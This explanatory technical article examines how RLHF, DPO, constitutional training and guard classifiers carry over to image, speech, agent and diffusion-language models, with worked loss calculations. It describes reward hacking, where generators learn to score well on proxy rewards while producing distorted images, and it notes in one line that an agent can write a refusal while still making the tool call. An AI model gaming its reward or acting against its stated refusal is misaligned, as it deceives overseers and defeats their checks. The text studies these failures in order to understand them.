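# What breaks when alignment techniques are moved to other model architectures and modalities

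## The alignment methods and the kinds of model they are moved to

Alignment techniques are training methods and filters that developers use to make an AI model behave as people intend, for example by following instructions, not making things up, and refusing harmful requests. Four are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a model on people's choices between outputs. Constitutional methods replace some of those choices with written principles that an AI applies. Safety classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

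Researchers developed the current forms of all four techniques mostly on text chat models, which read text and write it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers have since applied them to models that generate images, process speech, operate computers and move robot arms. When a technique fails on one of these models, it is usually because it relied on something specific to text, so this section describes the text version first.

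### RLHF

A chat model begins as a language model trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. It can continue a question when the user wanted an answer. The standard method for fixing this comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors.

The recipe has three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers (supervised fine-tuning). Second, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, which predicts how much people would like the answer. Third, the chat model answered new prompts,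 the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many newer training runs replace PPO with GRPO, which scores a group of answers to one prompt and rewards those above the group's average.

The reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Under this rule, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(A's score − B's score), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

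A reward model only approximates human preferences, and it is most reliable on answers like the ones it learned from. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the chat model's probabilities drift away from those of a frozen earlier copy. If the penalty is too weak, the chat model can learn to produce answers that score well but nobody would want, which researchers call reward hacking.

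*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing, so companies rarely run the three steps just once.

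### DPO, with one pair worked through

DPO reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from what RLHF already maximises, which is reward minus β times the drift penalty. That problem has a known best solution:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the frozen model's probability for each answer y to prompt x, multiply it up or down according to the reward r, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add to one. Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the probabilities:

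$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\left(Z(x)\cdot\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

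- x is the prompt, y_w the answer people preferred (the winner) and y_l the one they rejected (the loser).
- 𝒟 is the dataset of such triples, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to answer y after prompt x.
- p_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
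- ρ(y) is the ratio of the two: above 1 if training has made answer y more likely, below 1 if less.
- σ is the logistic function from above, and log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Labellers preferred "I can't help" to "Sure thing". Treat each word as one token and take some invented probabilities, partway through training:

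| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help" (preferred) | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 2 |
| "Sure thing" (rejected) | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.5 |

The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.693 and −0.693, a difference of 1.386. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.139, σ(0.139) = 0.535, and the loss is −log 0.535 = 0.626. At the start of training the two models were identical, so both ratios were 1 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693. The model has therefore made a little progress on this pair. With β = 0.5, the same shift would reduce the loss to 0.405. With a larger β, the loss approaches zero after a smaller departure from the reference.

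The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If the preferred answer's probability had halved, to 0.04, and the rejected answer's had fallen to an eighth of its original value, the difference would still be 1.386 and the loss 0.626, even though the model would have become less likely to give the answer people wanted. Lambert notes that DPO training often lowers both probabilities, and that its practical effect is not well understood.

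Every number in the table came from multiplying token probabilities. An autoregressive model, which produces each token conditioned on those before it, already computes these probabilities when it generates text, so DPO's main input takes little extra computation.

### Written principles and safety classifiers

Human preference labels cost money, and an outsider can learn very little from tens of thousands of them about what the developer was aiming for. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels for harmlessness by using around ten principles written in plain language, but they kept human labels for helpfulness.

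Their method has two stages. In their example of the first, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hack. After several rounds, with principles drawn at random, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human rankings, and the rest of the procedure follows RLHF, with the researchers training a preference model and then running reinforcement learning against it.

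Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains why it objects to a harmful request. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, had often avoided controversial questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Developers track the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness with the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. They call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

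A safety classifier, or guard model, runs alongside the chat model without changing it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its input is a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Judging the two sides separately matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. Since the categories are part of the input, a developer can change the policy without retraining, though the classifier may do less well on categories far from those it was trained on.

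Newer guard models refine the same pattern. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that adds a "controversial" label for content that some applications would allow and others would not. One variant checks finished messages. The other attaches a small classifier to each token and checks the reply as the model writes it, so an operator can cut off a bad answer before it is finished. This second variant depends on the reply arriving as a stream of readable text.

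### The models on the receiving end

Diffusion models make most of the images and video that people think of as AI-generated. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that training starts from a process that gradually corrupts real data until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse it. To make a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, filling in coarse structure first and detail later. A video model does the same for many frames together. Flow models are closely related and learn a smooth path from noise to data. Many different denoising paths could end in the same picture, and calculating its exact probability would mean accounting for all of them. Lai and colleagues give this as a reason why plain DPO fails on diffusion models.

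Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They commonly have three parts: an encoder that turns an image into numerical vectors, a connector that converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, and a language model that processes them together with the text of the prompt. Developers may have trained the language model with RLHF or DPO before attaching the encoder. Audio-language models often have the same design, with an encoder for sound, so they can pick up a speaker's tone as well as the words. Other developers train a single natively multimodal model on text, images and sound together, and some of these models can also generate speech or images.

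*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that perceive, plan, call on tools and act with little human intervention. In the simplest case, the model writes a specially formatted piece of text, called a tool call, and ordinary software runs it, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or clicking a button. The software returns the result as new input, and the model continues. A robot policy takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Some policies write movements as tokens, much as a chat model writes words, while others generate them with a diffusion or flow component.

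The remaining kinds of model also read and write text, but they compute it differently. Most chat models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. A state-space model such as Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates as it reads. Mixtures of experts and state-space models normally remain autoregressive, so they can still compute the log-probabilities that DPO needs. It is less clear what happens to internal features that researchers found in ordinary transformers, such as the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose strength correlates with refusal. Diffusion language models often start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so training has to use a computable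 lower bound on the log-probability (the ELBO) instead of the exact value.

### Two meanings of transfer

People who say that an alignment technique "transfers" may mean either of two things.

Method transfer means re-running a technique on a different kind of model. Diffusion-DPO, for example, trains on prompts that each come with two generated images and a human label for the better one, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). These pairs are like the wifi pair, with images in place of sentences, but the loss has to be reworked because a diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of an image. RLHF also came to chat models by method transfer. Ouyang and colleagues trace it back to simulated robots and Atari games, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes its later extension to reward models that guide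 image generators.

Behaviour transfer means that a model applies what it learned in one setting to another without new training there. After RLHF on mostly English prompts, Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about code and would sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in the fine-tuning data.

An alignment method can work in a new modality even when the behaviour it trained in another modality does not carry over. DPO might work well on pairs of answers about photographs, yet a model that had DPO only on text might ignore that training when shown a photograph. Failures of behaviour transfer are also harder to notice. A team that re-runs a method knows it is doing so and has training curves to look at. But when a company connects an image encoder to a chat model that refuses well in text, the refusals may or may not carry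 over to images, without anyone having decided on it.

### What the methods take for granted

Five assumptions sit underneath the text versions. They hold well enough for a chat model that developers seldom need to state them.

1. The model can compute the probability of its output. DPO needs four such probabilities for every pair. RLHF needs them too, for the drift penalty and for PPO's updates.

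2. The reward can register what people care about. In text, the labeller and the reward model read the same words. A person watching a video may object to a flicker or a sixth finger, and a reward model can only penalise what survives in its own representation of the frames.

3. Harm can be read in the words. Llama Guard judges a written conversation, and the critiques in Constitutional AI are about written answers. "How do I mix these?" is an innocent sentence until one sees the photograph of the bottles that came with it.

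4. A refusal in words prevents the harm. A chat model that declines to give instructions has withheld the only thing it had to give. An agent can write a polite refusal and make the tool call anyway.

5. Training examples resemble deployment. Rafailov and colleagues start DPO from the model that produced the answers in the dataset, where they can, to limit the mismatch between the two. The match is harder to keep when the training data are short chats with a person and the deployed model spends hours reading web pages, error messages and the results of its own earlier actions.

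## Preference training when output probabilities can only be estimated

DPO compares a model's probabilities with those of its frozen reference copy. Reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO also compares the current model's probabilities with those of the version that generated the answers.

This second comparison exists because generating answers is slow. Developers generate a large batch, score it, and make several updates from it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, for example, split each batch into four parts and made one update per part. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Training corrects for this with an importance ratio w, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each token, GRPO then maximises

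$$\min\bigl(w\,A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\bigr)$$

Here A is the advantage, which is the difference between the answer's reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The clip function keeps w within δ of 1. With δ = 0.2, training stops reinforcing a token from an above-average answer once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and stops penalizing a token from a below-average answer once it is 20% less likely. Clipping keeps a batch that scored well by chance from changing the model too much.

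Either ratio is hard to compute for a diffusion model, because many denoising paths lead to the same picture. An exact formula for the picture's probability exists for deterministic sampling, but Lai and colleagues point out that it takes heavy computation, and that training through a whole sampling run can make gradients vanish or explode. Developers mainly get around this by either estimating the picture's probability or using the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead.

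### Diffusion-DPO, step by step

Wallace and colleagues took the estimation route in Diffusion-DPO (2024). Write y₀ for the finished picture, y_T for the pure noise it started from, and y₀:T for the whole path between them. At each step the model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose centre it has computed. The probability of one known path is therefore a product:

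$$p_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)=p(y_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)$$

Since this can't be summed over every path that ends in y₀, Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO argument to paths instead of pictures. It assigns the reward to a path, and its drift penalty compares distributions of paths. By the same algebra as before, a path's reward equals β times the log of its probability ratio, plus a constant that cancels within a pair. The penalty on paths is stricter than one on pictures because it is above zero even when two models make the same pictures by different paths.

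Preference data contain finished pictures, though, and no paths. The loss has to average over all the paths that could have led to each picture:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\bigl[R(y^w_{0:T})-R(y^l_{0:T})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

R is the path reward, and w and l mark the preferred and rejected pictures. Lai and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can train on this directly. There is generally no formula for the paths that end at a given picture, the distribution of those paths shifts with every update, and each path has a hundred to a thousand steps that both models must process for both pictures.

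The way out is Jensen's inequality. The function −log σ curves upward, so the average of its values is never lower than its value at the average. Moving the average over paths outside the function therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. A path's log-ratio is also a sum of log-ratios for single steps. If Δ_t is the preferred picture's log-ratio at step t minus the rejected picture's, the same inequality gives

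$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t)$$

Training can now pick one step at random and treat all T steps as if they were identical to it. Lowering the bound lowers the maximum possible value of the real loss, but the bound is tight only when the steps agree. If early steps favour the preferred picture and late steps favour the rejected one, the bound is well above the real loss, and part of the training signal goes into making the steps agree.

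Training still needs a partly noised picture. Taking one from the model's own denoising paths would bring back the original problem, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise directly to the finished picture: y_t = a_t y₀ + b_t ε, where ε is random noise and a_t and b_t set the mixture. This takes little compute, but the resulting pictures match those on the model's own paths only to the extent that the model has learned to reverse the noising process, and preference training can make that reversal less accurate.

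The last step uses the Gaussian shape. The log-probability of a Gaussian step depends on a squared distance, which turns into the model's squared error when it guesses the noise. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, state the result as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s(y^w)-s(y^l)]\bigr),\qquad s(y)=\omega_t\bigl(\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(y_t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\bigr)$$

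ε_θ and ε_ref are the noise guesses of the model in training and the reference model, and β now absorbs the factor T. The likelihood bound dictates the weight ω_t for each noise level, but developers often set it to a constant, which loosens the tie to probability a little more.

The resulting loss is simple to compute. It falls when the model improves on its reference more at denoising the preferred picture than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.50 on both pictures, and the trained model's is 0.46 on the preferred picture and 0.55 on the rejected one, a gap of 0.09. Errors of 0.52 and 0.61 would give the same gap and the same loss, even though the model has become worse at denoising both pictures. The method inherits this weakness from text DPO.

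In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a tiny diffusion model on points in eight clusters, labelled half the clusters as preferred, and ran Diffusion-DPO. The model missed the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of the data. These points are much simpler than photographs, but Jiang, Wen and Liu also tested a fix on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. They kept the original model and, at each sampling step, added an adjustable multiple of the difference between its prediction and the DPO-trained model's. This beat plain Diffusion-DPO on reward and diversity together, which suggests that plain Diffusion-DPO loses some quality to overfitting.

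### Denoising steps as actions

The alternative is to treat image generation as a sequence of decisions. Each denoising step is an action, the reward depends on the finished image, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that lead to high-reward images more likely. The probability of a single Gaussian step has an exact formula, so training doesn't require bounding or estimating the total probability of the image.

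DDPO (2023) applied PPO to diffusion models by treating each denoising step as an action. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025) extended this approach to flow models, which normally follow a deterministic path from their starting noise and so have no random actions to reinforce. Both methods make the path random by adding noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel to compensate. The model then generates a group of pictures for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and every step on a picture's path receives that picture's advantage. The GRPO formula applies as before, with denoising steps in place of tokens. DanceGRPO starts every picture in a group from the same noise and keeps the added noise at a constant level, while Flow-GRPO varies the level over the path and includes a KL penalty.

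A single reward for a long sampling path doesn't show which steps earned it. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue that most of each update is noise unrelated to the reward, and that close to half of the individual step updates may even work against it. They found that long Flow-GRPO runs began to produce images with artifacts.

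McAllister and colleagues' method treats the whole sampling run as one action. It generates two similar pictures from the same starting noise, scores both, and trains the model to shift every step on both paths toward the better picture, in proportion to the difference in reward. They report faster training than Flow-GRPO, higher rewards and fewer artifacts. The method assumes that a small change at a noisy intermediate step produces a similar change in the finished picture. They give good reasons to expect this in practice but say that counterexamples exist.

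### Why clipping stops working on flow models

Noise isn't the only trouble with this route. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that clipping, GRPO's protection against overshooting, worked on only one side. For a Gaussian step, the log of the importance ratio is

$$\log w_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s_t}$$

where Δμ is the distance training has moved the step's centre, s_t is the size of the noise added at that step, and ε is the random draw. The second term averages to zero. The first is never positive, so the ratios drift below 1.

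Suppose the clipping range is 0.9999 to 1.0001 and the drift puts the ratios between 0.9992 and 0.9998. No step on a good picture's path reaches the upper limit, so clipping never stops its push. Steps on bad pictures' paths are all below the lower limit and get no push. Wang and colleagues measured much the same pattern in Flow-GRPO. No steps were clipped at the upper limit during training, and clipping at the lower limit happened almost entirely at the final denoising step, where s_t is small.

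They contrast this with language models, where ratios come from discrete token probabilities. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a token's log-ratio also averages below zero on text generated by the old model. The more specific problem is that the shift and the spread both depend on s_t, which changes along the path, so no single clipping range suits every step.

Their repair adds the first term back, multiplies the result by s_t, and clips what is left, −Δμ·ε. It also reweights the steps so that none dominates, which reduced the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to 2.5-fold. To test it, they trained two image generators on three proxy scores: GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects; the accuracy of text drawn in the picture; and PickScore, a model of human preference. The gold score averages three other image-quality models that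 were not used in training, scaled so that the untrained generator gets 1.00.

| Generator and method | Training target | Proxy score, untrained | Proxy score, plain method | Proxy score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, plain method | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
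| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard barely changes the proxy scores and improves the gold scores in every row. Human raters also preferred its pictures when they compared 100 pairs for each of two targets. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval still ends with a gold score of 0.89, clearly worse than before training. Wang and colleagues say that better clipping can't fix a reward model that scores the wrong thing. The gold score also fails to reflect some defects. It rose under plain Flow-GRPO with PickScore even as the faces became nearly identical and the bodies became distorted.

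Running the experiments without a KL penalty favours GRPO-Guard, because Flow-GRPO normally includes one to prevent this sort of decline. Wang and colleagues fairly object that a heavy penalty slows improvement, but the table doesn't show how much GRPO-Guard adds when a moderate penalty is already in place.

### Diffusion language models and noisy margins

Diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, also lack exact output probabilities, so training relies on the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate it, a developer picks a random masking level, masks that share of the answer, measures how well the model predicts the masked words, and averages over repeated draws.

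*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the four log-probabilities in DPO with estimates of the corresponding ELBOs. Although these are unbiased estimates of the ELBOs, the loss computed from them is biased because −log σ is nonlinear.

Suppose the true margin, the number inside σ, is 1, so the loss should be −log σ(1) = 0.313. If the estimate is off by +2 half the time and by −2 the other half, the estimated margin is either 3 or −1. The losses are then 0.049 and 1.313, which average 0.681. That is close to 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, even though this model already ranks the pair correctly. The average gradient on the margin has magnitude 0.389 instead of 0.269, so training pushes about 45% too hard on a pair that needs little more work. A bigger batch of pairs doesn't help, because the average loss still converges to 0.681. The error is the gap in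 Jensen's inequality, the same gap that Diffusion-DPO uses to get a bound.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the bias in the loss is no larger than the typical (root-mean-square) error of the margin estimate. A developer can therefore reduce the bias and the variance together by making the margin less noisy. Their method, VRPO, does so in three ways:

- It takes more draws for each ELBO, eight by default. The variance falls in proportion to the number of draws.
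- It uses a new masking level for every draw, because several masked copies at the same level tell the developer less.
- It gives the current model and the reference model the same masked copies. If a copy happens to be hard, it is hard for both models, and most of the difficulty cancels in the subtraction.

The last of these, sharing copies, requires no extra computation and has by far the largest effect on the variance. With four draws, the margin's variance was 2.2 with shared copies and 2,184 without. With sharing, increasing the number of draws from one to eight reduced the variance from 44 to 1.0.

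Zhu and colleagues then trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval (instruction following), and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard (preference on difficult requests). Some other gains were tiny, such as 0.1 on MT-Bench. Eight draws take about eight times the computation of one, though the total stayed below 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining.

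The lower variance accounted for less of this gain than the theory might suggest. With a single draw, the model already reached 80.1 on GSM8K and 13.5 on Arena-Hard, so most of the Arena-Hard gain needed no extra draws. Turning off the shared copies multiplied the variance by about a thousand, but GSM8K only fell from 82.8 to 82.0, and Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6. Code writing suffered more, with HumanEval falling from 51.2 to 47.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate copies expose the model to more varied data. Noisy margins clearly distort the loss, but the damage to the finished model is uneven and sometimes hard to detect.

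The ELBO is also a lower bound, so even a perfect estimate of it can be lower than the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues consider this gap negligible in a well-trained model. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *d-TreeRPO*, are more concerned about it, and they also think that repeated draws often take too much compute for reinforcement learning. They use a single pass through the model, which predicts all the newly written words at once from the text that preceded them. This takes little compute and involves no random masking, but it ignores how the new words depend on each other. They proved that the resulting error shrinks as the model grows more confident, so they train for confidence late in the run, when the model has less need to explore. Their model scored 86.2 points higher than LLaDA on Sudoku and 4.5 points higher on GSM8K, but they also changed how it assigns rewards, so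 the gains can't all be attributed to the better estimates.

Blockwise diffusion models, which write text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only inside each block, avoid most of the problem. *DiRL* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability of each decoding step that such a model actually took and runs GRPO on those probabilities. The paper describes this as the first unbiased version of GRPO for diffusion language models. It essentially applies DDPO's method to text, computing exact probabilities for the path to an answer without computing the probability of the finished answer.

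### Mixtures of experts: exact probabilities, unstable ratios

A mixture-of-experts model can compute every probability exactly, but the ratio between a token's probabilities before and after an update can still be too erratic to train on. A small update can change which sub-networks the router picks for a token, so the two probabilities come from partly different sub-networks.

Zheng and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, measured this in a 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers. After each update, about 10% of the experts the model activated for the same answer changed. Token ratios swung widely, and GRPO failed to converge properly. The team's first fix, Routing Replay, stored the old expert choices and forced the updated model to reuse them when computing the ratios. This worked, but it took extra memory and communication and could limit the model's usable capacity.

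Their replacement, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here p_old is the model that wrote the answer and |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a good answer has four tokens with ratios 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.8. Under GRPO, with the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.27 that the Qwen team tuned for it, the first token gets no update and the others get weights of 0.5, 1.25 and 0.8. The four ratios multiply to 1, so GSPO gives every token a weight of 1. Changes in the probabilities of single tokens largely cancel, and the probability of the whole answer stays fairly steady.

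In the Qwen team's tests, GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and outperformed GRPO with Routing Replay on mathematics and programming, using the same amount of computation. The team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models, and *ACLArena* (2026) adopted it for training agents through several stages, citing its stability over long tasks.

It is less clear why this works. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model by removing the importance weights and keeping only the clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. The test covered only one model and one mathematics dataset, but it suggests that clipping accounts for most of the benefit. That would fit with the problems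 that broken clipping causes in flow models.

GSPO also has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that a single ratio doesn't show which tokens deserve credit, and that the narrow clipping range can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit, however many separate steps it contains.

### Choosing between the estimates

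| Choice | Bias | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Two bounds, plus noised pictures in place of real paths | High for each pair: one random step stands for the whole path | Low: uses stored pairs |
| Denoising steps as actions | None in the step probabilities, but lopsided clipping on flow models | High: one reward covers every step | High: new groups of pictures throughout training |
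| DPO with ELBOs and VRPO | The ELBO's gap, plus a curvature error that shrinks with the variance | Low with shared copies and eight draws | About eight times that of a single draw |
| Single-pass estimate | Ignores links between new words; smaller in a confident model | None from masking | Low: one pass |
| Blockwise model with GRPO | None in the steps the model took | That of ordinary GRPO | Requires a blockwise model |
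| GSPO | The averaged ratio is not the exact correction | Low | No Routing Replay, but less detail about which tokens helped |

For image models, the choice depends mostly on whether the team has a reward it trusts enough to optimise over thousands of pictures. If it only has stored human choices, Diffusion-DPO is the natural starting point, though it is biased because it avoids generating pictures during training. A team with a good automatic score can treat denoising steps as actions and avoid the bounds, but it should also track at least one quality measure that the training doesn't optimise. In *GRPO-Guard*'s experiments, most of the damaged generators would have looked successful if judged by the proxy score alone.

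For a diffusion language model, sharing the masked copies is the obvious first change because it requires no extra computation. Going from four draws to eight is a closer call, since it doubled the computation and added half a point on GSM8K and 0.1 on IFEval.

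## Reward models and human labels for images, video and sound

Even with repaired clipping, training on GenEval made Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures worse, because the reward left out most of what people want from a picture. Developers of text models can often avoid this problem by rewarding answers that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that this is rarely possible for image generation. Some image rewards are models of human taste, and others are rules that each measure a single attribute, such as the number of objects or the letters on a sign.

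### How image reward models are built

Many image reward models start from CLIP, a picture encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. ImageReward is fine-tuned in a similar way from a related model called BLIP. The Aesthetic Score is a small network that turns CLIP's vector for a picture into a number. All of these run quickly, but they can't assess anything the vector leaves out. Captions rarely mention the shape of a tennis racket or the number of fingers holding it, so training on them did little to make CLIP's vectors capture such details.

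Object detectors can provide a more literal reward by checking whether an image contains the objects named in the prompt. Grounding DINO (GDino), for example, takes a phrase and draws a box around whatever matches it. A twisted chair still gets the full reward if the detector recognises it as a chair. Text-rendering rewards similarly use optical character recognition (OCR) to check whether the requested text appears in the image.

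The newest reward models are mostly vision-language models acting as judges. Some output a score directly, as text reward models do. With others, the developer asks a yes-or-no question about the picture and uses the probability of "yes". These judges are more accurate than CLIP-based scorers, but a training run has to query a large model for every picture. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tried to reduce the cost by turning an image generator into a reward model. They added a scoring head to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human choices. Since diffusion models learn from noisy pictures, the training adds noise to both pictures in a pair and lowers the model's confidence to match:

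$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{2\,(2s^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

Here r is the score, s is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function in Bradley–Terry. If A's score is 0.3 higher, the probability is 98% without noise and 62% at s = 0.5. The model came close to strong vision-language judges with much less computation.

It is unclear how far improving the reward model can prevent reward hacking. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, report that RewardDance, which has up to 26 billion parameters and writes an assessment before scoring, resists reward hacking better than models that output a score directly. He and colleagues reply that a larger reward model can still fail on pictures unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such pictures. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes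 how a frozen reward model becomes miscalibrated as the generator's output moves away from the data the reward model was trained on.

### One generator trained on four rewards

The most direct evidence about what these rewards miss comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which writes pictures as sequences of tokens and therefore has exact probabilities, so errors in estimating probabilities can't explain the results. They used four rewards:

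- HPS, for human preference;
- GDino, for the presence of the right objects;
- ORM, a vision-language judge fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and GDino together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight measures of quality and prompt match along the way.

Each reward mainly improved measures similar to itself. The GDino and ORM runs gained steadily on their own scores, while their human-preference and aesthetic scores fell. The HPS run's pictures scored higher for looks but lower for containing the right objects, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and two vision-language judges showed no consistent improvement under any reward. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

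The pictures differed in the same way. HPS produced vivid colours and striking backgrounds, while GDino and ORM produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. All four runs also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models could detect such errors. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artifacts for the same prompt, and measured how often each reward model scored the clean one higher. Ties counted as half, so random guessing would give 0.50.

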